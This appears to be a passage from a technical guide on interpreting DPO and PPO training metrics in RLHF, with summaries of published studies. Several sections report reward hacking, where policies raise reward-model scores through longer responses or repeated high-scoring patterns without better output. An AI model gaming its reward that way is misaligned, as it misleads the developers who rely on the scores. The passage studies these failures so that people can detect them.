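The chosen reward on the preference pairs did not reflect the 30-point loss in routing accuracy. Tasks whose correct answers lost more log-probability also lost more accuracy, but the two losses were not proportional. The log-probabilities of correct answers fell 1.4 times as far for routing as for JSON, while accuracy fell almost nine times as far. Correct answers became less likely even for extraction, but the log-probabilities of wrong answers in the same format fell two to three and a half times as much, so the model still picked the right answer.

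Yuan also split the rewards by type of preference pair. About two thirds of the pairs contrasted a detailed answer with a shorter, vaguer one, and the rest contrasted a correct tool call with a wrong one. The margin was 8.1 for the first type and 4.9 for the second when measured with the compressed 4-bit weights used in training. With the base model's original 16-bit weights, the margins were 2.5 and 4.0, so the second type had the larger one. The average chosen reward was +0.05 with the 4-bit weights and −0.03 with the 16-bit weights, so a rule that accepts only positive chosen rewards would have accepted the trained model with the former and rejected it with the latter.

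The study used one small model and synthetic pairs, and training changed only a small part of the network. It also has no comparison run without the supervised term, so it can't show whether the fall in the log-probabilities of rejected responses caused the damage.

### Using the curves without a fixed threshold

The separate curves show how each response contributes to a growing margin. If the chosen reward is steady and the rejected reward is falling, the policy is mainly learning what to avoid. If both are falling quickly, as in run B, the policy is becoming less likely to produce any of the responses in the dataset, and an engineer should read fresh samples to see what it writes instead. In a safety run, the engineer should count the refusals in those samples. Log-probabilities of known good answers to other tasks can also provide a quick check on abilities that the preference pairs don't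 cover.

No single limit on the chosen reward works for every run. The reward's scale depends on $\beta$ and, unless the loss averages over tokens, on response length. A change of −30 is small per token in a 1,000-token response but very large in a 20-token one. The reward's expected sign depends on who wrote the chosen responses and whether the reference model trained on them. In online runs, the chosen responses change during training, so the curve no longer follows a fixed set of texts. An engineer can still set a limit for one combination of model, dataset and loss by comparing the curve with judged samples from several checkpoints, but would have to repeat the comparison after changing any of the three.

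## Reward scores and losses in RLHF with PPO

The reward score in a PPO log measures the responses that the policy is currently writing. No metric in a DPO run on a fixed dataset does this. The PPO log also contains losses, but they are much less informative than in supervised training.

### One PPO update

Once the policy has written a batch of responses and the reward model has scored them, the trainer divides each response's reward among its tokens. Every token carries its own part of the KL penalty, and the last token, $T$, also receives the score:

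$$R_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t = T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Before each token, the value model predicts $V_t$, the total reward still to come. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this model is often just a small output layer attached to the policy. The trainer compares successive predictions with the rewards and combines the differences into an advantage for each token:

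$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the advantage estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the reward received from that token onward minus the value model's prediction. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) got the highest reward in its PPO runs with $\lambda = 1$, and a lower reward with every smaller value tested.

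Here is a three-token response with a score of 2.0, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$:

| Token | Log-ratio to reference model | Reward | Value prediction | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.02 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 3 | +0.7 | +1.93 | 1.8 | 0.13 |

The rewards add up to 1.90, which is the score minus a penalty of 0.10. The value model predicted only 1.5, so all three tokens get a positive advantage.

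Finally, the trainer updates the policy, usually in several steps per batch. Let $\rho_t$ be the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy generated the batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the start of the batch, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. If a token's probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still correct it.

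### Why the policy loss stays near zero

At the first step on a batch, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every $\rho_t$ is 1 and the loss is minus the average advantage. PPO trainers usually normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which makes both the average advantage and this first loss zero.

This holds however good or bad the policy is. Suppose one policy's responses score 8, 9 and 10 and another's score −3, −2 and −1. If the value model predicts the same reward for each response, the normalised advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases. The loss is zero for both policies, but its gradient is not, so both can still learn.

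During the remaining steps on the batch, the loss can fall only slightly, because clipping counts each positive advantage at most $1+\epsilon$ times and each negative one at least $1-\epsilon$ times. Since the advantages average zero, the lowest possible loss is $-\epsilon$ times their average absolute value. Normalisation keeps that average at or below 1, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the loss can't go below −0.2. The ratios return to 1 and the loss to zero at the start of the next batch.

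A PPO loss curve is therefore not expected to trend downward. The policy loss of −0.005 at the start of verl's example run is ordinary, and a similar value 1,000 steps later would not mean that training had failed. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* misleadingly describes this metric as an indication of how well the policy is performing.

Without normalisation, the initial loss would be minus the average advantage, which depends on how far the value model underestimated the rewards, so it wouldn't measure the policy's quality either.

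### Value loss, clip fraction and step-to-step KL

A high value loss means that the value model predicts rewards poorly, which makes the advantages noisy. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that the loss spikes or becomes NaN when a run is going badly. A low loss means only that the rewards are predictable. If every response scores −3 and the value model has learned to predict −3, the loss is zero. The loss also depends on the reward scale, since doubling all rewards and predictions quadruples it.

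The clip fraction is the share of policy updates that clipping limits. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, for all their models and datasets. Removing clipping slightly improved performance, so a low clip fraction was normal in those runs. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, the ratios between the new and old policy's probabilities are all 1, so the clip fraction is always zero.

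A rising clip fraction is a warning that the policy is moving too far on old samples. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems by varying how many times the trainer reused each batch. It used GRPO, which replaces the value model with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. Clip fractions grew with reuse, training became unstable at around eight passes over each batch, and most configurations collapsed by 16.

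TRL also logs a clip fraction for the value model, and the older documentation gives 0.3 to 0.6 as a common range. Ahmadian and colleagues observed far lower clip fractions for the policy.

A sudden jump in the KL between successive policies suggests that the learning rate is too high or that the trainer is reusing samples too often. This KL can stay low throughout a run even if the policy moves far from the reference model, because many small updates in the same direction add up.

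*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a table of symptoms and remedies for unstable runs. If the reward improves and then collapses, the table recommends cutting the learning rate by a factor of two to five or increasing the KL penalty. If the gradient keeps reaching its size limit, the table's diagnosis is that the updates are too aggressive. These rules help when a run visibly breaks down, but a run can also fail while its reward is still rising.

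### What the reward score measures

Because the reward score is computed on newly sampled responses, it can reveal changes that the DPO loss and margin miss. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the loss fell while most of the probability moved to C, which wasn't in the dataset. If the policy in a PPO run shifted the same way, about three quarters of the sampled responses would be C, and the reward model would score all of them. If it scored C below A and B, the mean reward would fall, which would reveal the problem immediately. But if it wrongly scored C above them, the mean reward would rise as the policy got worse.

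PPO logs usually include the score both before and after the KL penalty. Suppose the raw score rises from 1.0 to 2.5 while the KL divergence from the reference model grows from 0 to 20. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the penalised score falls from 1.0 to 0.5, so the policy is doing worse on the full objective. With $\beta = 0.02$, it rises to 2.1. The raw score better tracks how the reward model rates the text, while the penalised score shows whether the optimiser is improving the full objective. Penalised scores from runs with different $\beta$ are not comparable, and if a trainer adjusts $\beta$ during a run, the penalised score can change even when the policy doesn't.

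The sign of the logged penalty also needs checking. Hugging Face's current documentation defines the non-score reward as $\beta$ times the KL and subtracts it from the score, while the older version defines it as the negated penalty. Some trainers also normalise each batch's scores before using them. A curve of normalised scores stays near zero even if the policy improves, so the log should also keep the original scores.

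Reward scores can be a fair guide to the relative quality of several policies when one reward model rates them on the same prompts. Ahmadian and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to compare PPO with simpler methods, including RLOO, which replaces the value model with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The ranking by test reward mostly matched the ranking by GPT-4 win rate. On Reddit summaries, for instance, RLOO with four samples per prompt had a win rate of 77.9%, compared with 67.6% for PPO. They used each method's checkpoint with the highest test reward and did not study over-optimisation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how far reward can rise in a single run before quality suffers.

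### A run whose reward rose without better responses

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) gives a well-known example of a misleading reward curve. PPO started from a supervised model with 7 billion parameters, a version of LLaMA further trained on Chinese text. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 Chinese preference pairs. PPO training used 20,000 helpfulness prompts and 8,000 harmlessness prompts, sampling 128 responses at a time and updating on 32 at a time.

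With a plain PPO implementation, the training loss converged steadily and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement over the supervised model. The policy had begun to repeat patterns that earned unusually high scores. The team calls this pattern collapse, and neither the reward nor the losses revealed it.

To find more useful metrics, the team compared good and bad runs. Four things changed when the reward and the human evaluations diverged:

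| Metric | Change in the collapsed policy |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the policy's responses | Fell |
| KL divergence from the supervised model | Rose |
| Average response length | Rose |
| Distribution of reward scores | Developed a long tail |

Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, measured here on the policy's own responses. If a policy typically gives its own tokens a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is about 2, and at 0.8 it is about 1.25. A fall in perplexity means that the policy is giving higher probabilities to the tokens it generates, as one would expect if it repeats the same pattern.

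The mean reward does not show whether the scores have a long tail. It is 1 if every response scores 1, but also if 90% score 0 and 10% score 10. Zheng and colleagues found that the distribution of scores on held-out prompts kept its shape while training was stable and became long-tailed after the collapse. They conclude that the best policy should appear before the collapse. A histogram of scores for a fixed set of prompts is enough to check for this change, and reading the responses in the tail may show which pattern the policy has learned.

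These metrics are better at detecting serious failures than at distinguishing models of similar ability, which the team found hard to do with any of them. Every method they tried, including the stable ones, changed response length and perplexity in similar ways early in training, so a change in either does not prove collapse. The team gave no thresholds and chose the metrics after seeing which runs had failed.

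Their remedy, PPO-max, normalises and clips the rewards, subtracts a KL penalty for each token, trains the value model before the first policy update, and mixes in pretraining data. They considered the limits on how far the policy can move to be the most important of these changes. A weaker KL penalty gave higher rewards but moved the policy further from the original. Looser limits on the rewards also raised scores without improving human evaluations. In one run with a KL penalty of 0.05, the responses improved considerably while the KL divergence stayed close to zero.

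PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps, and annotators preferred its model to the supervised one. On English prompts about harmful topics, they preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5%, with ties making up the rest. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. A rising reward can accompany real improvement, but the reward curve alone didn't distinguish the successful runs from the collapsed ones. The team lists this as a limitation and calls for a better indicator of performance during training.

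### Response length and reward

Longer responses were one sign of collapse in that study, but length can also account for much of the reward gain in a run that looks successful. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the gain came from length in LLaMA 7B models trained with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT, with questions that need long answers; Stack, with technical questions; and RLCD, with conversations.

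One study sorted responses into 20-token length groups and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Any gain within a group could not come from a shift toward longer responses.

| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO | Total reward gain | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 53.4% |
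| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire increase in reward came from longer responses. The share that did not come from length was higher on Stack, probably because responses there were already close to the length limit. On both datasets, few responses from before and after PPO had the same length, which makes comparisons at equal length less reliable. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, and the shares not due to length were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1% across the three datasets.

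The reward models were the main cause of the growth in response length. Their scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets. Changes to PPO that discouraged long responses reduced this growth but also reduced the reward.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and ran PPO with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. Win rates against the supervised model, with simulated human judges, were almost the same as before:

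| Dataset | PPO with reward model | PPO with length reward | Longest of 8 supervised responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The last column is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the judges just preferred longer text. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, whereas the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only runs also lowered the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD, even though the responses became longer. The team suggests that the penalty prevents repetitive padding, so the policy has to add descriptive content to reach the target length. Even so, training on the full reward model did not clearly beat training for length alone, so the reward model taught the policy little else that these judges value.

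More recent work with a larger model shows the same confounding of reward with response length. Çağatan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B using RLOO with ordinary clipping, and also using their own method, CFPO, which replaces clipping with a smooth penalty on large changes in probability. Under RLOO, reward rose quickly and responses grew longer, while CFPO kept the length stable.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | IFEval |
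|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 3.5% | 5.2% | 59.6 |
| RLOO | 18.2% | 7.3% | 47.0 |
| CFPO | 17.1% | 11.3% | 55.6 |

RLOO has the highest raw win rate, but correcting for length removes most of its advantage over the starting model. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, also fell by over 12 points, and the reward curve did not show this drop.

PPO doesn't always lengthen responses. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA 7B on HH-RLHF, the PPO policy's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 60 for RLOO and 104 for DPO. PPO also had the lowest win rate of the methods they compared, at 32.0%. A large change in length in either direction is a reason to compare rewards among responses of similar length and read some samples.

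### Reward-model accuracy as a forecast

The reward score is only as reliable as the reward model that produces it. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, but accuracy only weakly predicts how well the policy will perform.

Zheng and colleagues' reward models were nearly as accurate after 200 training steps, about a fifth of an epoch, as after a full epoch. But when they used a 200-step model for PPO, the results were poor.

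In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for between 2 and 5,730 steps to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers. They then used these models to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, with PPO. The reward models' accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

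The evidence for a paradox is fairly weak. The policies were small, all the prompts came from one dataset of factual questions, and other reward models judged the results. Those judges were 70% to 78% accurate, hardly better than the most accurate reward models used in training, so their errors may have affected the ranking. The best reward models also didn't differ from the most accurate ones in a consistent way across tasks. Their rewards varied more on relevance and completeness but less on factuality, and the KL divergence was lower on relevance but higher on the other two tasks.

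*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while the policy learns from the differences between them. If one reward model gives three responses scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the two have the same accuracy, but the first provides a much weaker signal about which response to make more likely.

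The paper measures this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

When the variance is low, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the starting variance averaged over prompts. If the three responses in the example are equally likely, the second reward model has 1,600 times the variance of the first, so the lower bound on training time is about 12 times as long with the first. The proof assumes very small updates and exact gradients, so it describes a tendency and can't predict how long a real run will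 take.

They tested the idea with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters and a gold reward from a strong public reward model. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. A sixth ranked every pair exactly as the gold reward did, but with its scores squeezed together. The team put all the scores on a common scale:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
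|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with scores squeezed into a narrow range raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the gold reward more than training directly on the gold reward did. The gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

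These correlations come from only six reward models. The researchers built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, which helps explain the negative correlations. The paper doesn't claim that accuracy is harmful in general. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, because with learned reward models the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

High reward variance is not enough if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The fastest-rising reward score therefore did not identify the best reward model for training. The best choice also depended on the starting policy, so a published accuracy ranking is not enough to choose a reward model.

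An engineer can measure reward variance before training, with little compute, by sampling several responses to each prompt from the starting policy and checking how much their scores differ. If the reward curve is flat during training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests either raising the learning rate or checking the reward model. The earlier measurement can help to choose between them, because the reward model is the more likely cause if the scores hardly differ between responses.

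### Stability metrics in a 2026 study

Some recent papers summarise a whole run with a few stability figures. In *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the proposed method divides each response's reward among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. The team compared it with ordinary PPO, using Gemma 2 9B as the policy and RM-Gemma-2B as the reward model, with three random seeds. They reported four metrics and treated lower values as better for each. These are the averages for steps 5,000 to 6,000:

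| Metric | Ordinary PPO | S2T-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL from the reference model | 0.0052 | 0.0084 |
| Mean change in the PPO objective between logged steps | 0.0111 | 0.0072 |
| Mean variance of reward scores | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Variance of the policy's entropy over time | 2.95 | 2.85 |

GPT-4o mini preferred the new method's responses in about 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, and ordinary PPO's in 36.5%. Yet ordinary PPO had better KL and reward variance. The new method was ahead on the other two metrics, but by less than the reported spread. For example, the change in the objective for ordinary PPO was 0.011 ± 0.026.

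Reward variance is an odd metric to keep low, since Razin and colleagues found that higher variance at the start speeds up learning. A policy that always wrote the same mediocre response would have no variance. The change in the objective is also a weak measure of progress. Normalisation returns the PPO loss to zero at the start of every batch, so a small change between steps indicates only that the updates are gentle. A run with a learning rate of zero would score perfectly on both KL and the change in the objective without improving its responses.

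## How on-policy and off-policy data change what the metrics mean

The DPO loss has the same formula whether the pairs come from a fixed dataset or were just written by the policy, but its value means something different in each case. In an offline run, the loss is computed on a fixed set of pairs that the policy can learn to fit. In an online run, the trainer samples new responses from the policy for every batch and a judge labels them, so the pairs change as the policy changes.

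Suppose the reference model writes good and bad responses equally often, and every good response beats every bad one. If a pair contains two responses of the same quality, its label is arbitrary. Training shifts probability from bad responses to good ones and changes nothing else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the metrics are:

| Policy's share of good responses | Loss on original pairs | Loss on fresh pairs | Reward accuracy on fresh pairs |
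|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | none, as all margins are zero |
| 75% | 0.666 | 0.673 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.641 | 0.674 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.591 | 0.689 | 51% |

Ties count as half right in the accuracy figures. On the original pairs, the loss falls steadily and reward accuracy is 75% in each of the last three rows. On fresh pairs, the loss falls slightly and then rises almost to its starting value, while accuracy drops toward chance. The policy improves in every row, but as it improves, it less often produces both a good and a bad response to the same prompt.

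### Why the online loss can stay at 0.693

A short calculation shows when the loss on fresh pairs can't fall at all. Suppose the margins are spread symmetrically around zero, so that a margin of $+a$ is as common as one of $-a$. The average loss on two such pairs is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log(1+e^{-a}) + \log(1+e^{a})\Big] = \log 2 + \log\cosh\frac{a}{2}$$

The last term is never negative, so the mean loss is at least $\log 2$, or 0.693. With margins of ±1 the loss is 0.813, and with ±3 it is 1.549. The bound also holds for any distribution of margins with a mean of zero, because the loss is convex.

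Symmetric margins mean the policy's implicit reward doesn't distinguish its better responses from its worse ones. The policy can still improve, because the labels come from the judge. At a margin of zero, the gradient has half its maximum weight, and each update raises the probability of the response the judge preferred. The next batch contains different responses, on which the margins may again average zero.

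A flat online loss is therefore compatible with steady improvement but isn't evidence of it, because a run whose weights never update also has a loss of 0.693.

The source of the responses also affects the expected sign of the implicit rewards. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

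which is never negative. Averaged over the reference model's samples, it is never positive. For the policy with 90% good responses, the average is −0.051 on the original responses and +0.037 on fresh ones. Falling chosen and rejected rewards are common offline, but if both are clearly negative on fresh samples, the samples may be stale or the code may be wrong. The equation assumes that the trainer uses every sample. If it keeps only the best and worst of a larger group, the average can differ.

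### Better classifiers that write worse responses

A team at Google DeepMind tested the effect of the data source directly. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained online and offline policies with the same loss, starting model and preference labels. They used IPO, which sets a target for the log-ratio gap $\Delta$:

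$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At the paper's default $\beta$ of 0.1, the target is 5. The main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but the appendix formula gives $1/(2\beta)$, which also fits the statement that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

The policies were T5X models with 770 million parameters. The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the training pairs. Offline policies trained directly on these pairs. For the online runs, a smaller proxy preference model first learned from the same pairs and then labelled the responses the policy sampled, so neither method had better information about preferences.

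The gold model also measured win rates, on 2,048 prompts, against a fixed policy trained online with gold labels. Online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the team tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline runs and only one configuration for the online runs. The metrics from DPO-style logs favoured the offline policies:

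| Measure | Offline policies | Online policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy on the original pairs | Rose from chance to 60–70% | Stayed near or below 50% |
| Log-probability of the original chosen responses | Fell most | Fell less |
| Reward accuracy on the policy's own samples | About chance | About chance |
| Peak win rate | Lower | Higher |

An online policy never trains on the original pairs, so there is little reason to expect it to do well on them. As it learns from one batch, its responses change, so the next batch contains different pairs. On every dataset, the method with the higher reward accuracy was the worse of the two.

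Tang and colleagues also found little correlation between a policy's accuracy and its win rate within offline training. They used a single run with default settings for each dataset, so the test is limited. The result agrees with the weak correlations that Rafailov and colleagues found across many more settings, and with evidence that ranking accuracy and win rate diverge when the policy is far from the reference model.

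The log-probability of chosen responses was expected to fall somewhat, because the starting model had been trained on both responses in every pair. It fell most steeply in offline training, which suggests that the policies often achieved their higher accuracy by making both responses less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

Accuracy on the policies' own samples stayed at chance level throughout training, even online. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, an ideal policy would rank its own responses perfectly, so the team concluded that all of its policies were far from optimal. Chance-level accuracy is also consistent with the symmetric margins in the convexity argument, but doesn't prove them. Nor does this accuracy measure quality, since a policy with 99% good responses scores only 51% in the earlier example.

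### The same pairs in a different order

Online training might work better only because its responses are more varied or of higher quality. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and reused them as an offline dataset. With the pairs in their original order, the offline run reproduced the online one, and training statistics such as the loss matched to within about 0.1%.

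They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. On three of the four datasets, the resulting policies were hardly better than those trained offline in the ordinary way. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, they came much closer to the online policies. The pairs, labels and loss had not changed, but most pairs no longer resembled what the policy was generating when it trained on them. A small amount of shuffling did not make the policies worse.

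Better responses alone didn't close the gap either. Offline training barely improved on the starting model when both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, even though that policy had a high win rate. It worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

These results depend partly on the loss and the size of the policy. With a loss that only raises the probability of the preferred response, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of the three tasks, while the gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly.

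In the replay experiment, losing one or two batches was enough to make the learning curves diverge drastically. A difference between two single runs may therefore have nothing to do with the setting that an engineer changed.

### From offline to online in steps

Lanchantin and colleagues studied training that ranged from offline to online, using a larger and newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That same model generated the offline pairs before training, so the data started on-policy and became off-policy as the model changed. In the semi-online runs, the trainer synced the generating model with the model being trained every $s$ updates.

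For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contrasted a correct response with an incorrect one. These are the percentages of correct answers on three tests:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
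| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points on Math500 and 5 points on AMC23, so the last four rows are hard to tell apart. Responses up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones, which fits the finding that light shuffling does no harm.

For instruction following, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each user prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. The evaluations were AlpacaEval, with its correction for length, and Arena-Hard, each with two judges:

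| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

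Two column headings in the paper's table are swapped, as its error ranges and a second table show. The scores listed there under Arena-Hard, 62.8 for online DPO and 59.1 for GRPO, are AlpacaEval scores with GPT-4o as the judge. On Arena-Hard, the leading method still depends on the judge.

Online training isn't always better than offline training. A 2025 study of reward models, discussed below, made six comparisons with small models. In three of them, DPO on response pairs generated by the starting model beat PPO or GRPO. Most of the six comparisons used a single random seed.

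The mathematics runs also show a selection effect in online logs. The trainer skipped a problem when the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because it couldn't form a pair. In a run that mixed both tasks, it skipped roughly half of the mathematics problems. As a policy improves, the easiest problems drop out, so the loss and margin are computed on a changing and probably harder set.

### Updating the reference model

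In the semi-online and online mathematics runs, the trainer updated the reference model along with the generating model, but for instruction following it kept the reference model fixed. Each time the policy is copied into the reference model, every logged margin resets to zero and the loss resets to 0.693.

With $s = 100$, the loss should therefore return to 0.693 every 100 updates. With $s = 1$, if the trainer updates the reference model before each step, the loss is 0.693 at every step, apart from rounding errors. The loss then carries no information about the policy, although the gradient isn't zero and the policy keeps learning. The implicit rewards measure change since the last reference update, not since the start of the run.

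Without these updates, response length was prone to collapse during online DPO on mathematics. Early in training, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so the preferred answer in a pair tended to be the shorter one. In unstable runs, responses became extremely short and the reward on held-out problems fell, while in stable runs responses gradually grew longer.

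For instruction following, responses grew longer over time because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. In the online mathematics runs, the chosen responses did not lose much log-probability, unlike those under Tang and colleagues' offline policies. Adding a loss term to keep their probability high did not help.

### Pairs from two sources

Some runs combine both kinds of data within a pair. A stronger model or a person writes the chosen response in advance, and the current policy generates the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO on such pairs with a small $\beta$ is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

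The reason is that when margins are small, the gradient has about the same weight on every pair:

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

The second term averages zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities sum to one, so to a first approximation only the push toward the chosen responses is left. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for further supervised fine-tuning. On school mathematics, the scores were 79.7 and 79.5.

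A growing margin in such a run may reflect little more than the policy learning to imitate the chosen responses. The policy can also reach high reward accuracy by distinguishing another writer's style from its own, regardless of how good the responses are.

Pan and colleagues also added a small share of on-policy data to an offline dataset. A 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were high quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were low quality. An average margin over such a mixture combines two different measurements, so engineers should log the two sources separately.

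### Entropy in online training

An online run samples from the current policy, so it can track the entropy of the next-token distribution on text the policy generates. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.20. When entropy is very low, repeated samples for a prompt are nearly identical, which leaves little to compare during training.

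*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) explains why entropy tends to fall. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution, while rewarding an unlikely one spreads it out. A model that starts out fairly competent earns most of its rewards from likely tokens, so its entropy decreases overall. Making several updates on the same batch strengthens this effect. Rounding errors in 16-bit log-probabilities can also contribute, because they cause clipping to limit increases in probability more tightly than decreases.

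Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy collapse in all their mathematics runs except offline DPO, even while average response length remained stable. A collapse in the offline run may have gone undetected, because they measured entropy on generated responses, which in that run didn't come from the current policy. Entropy fell less when they trained on instruction following with a reward model. Adding an entropy term to the loss did not reliably keep entropy stable.

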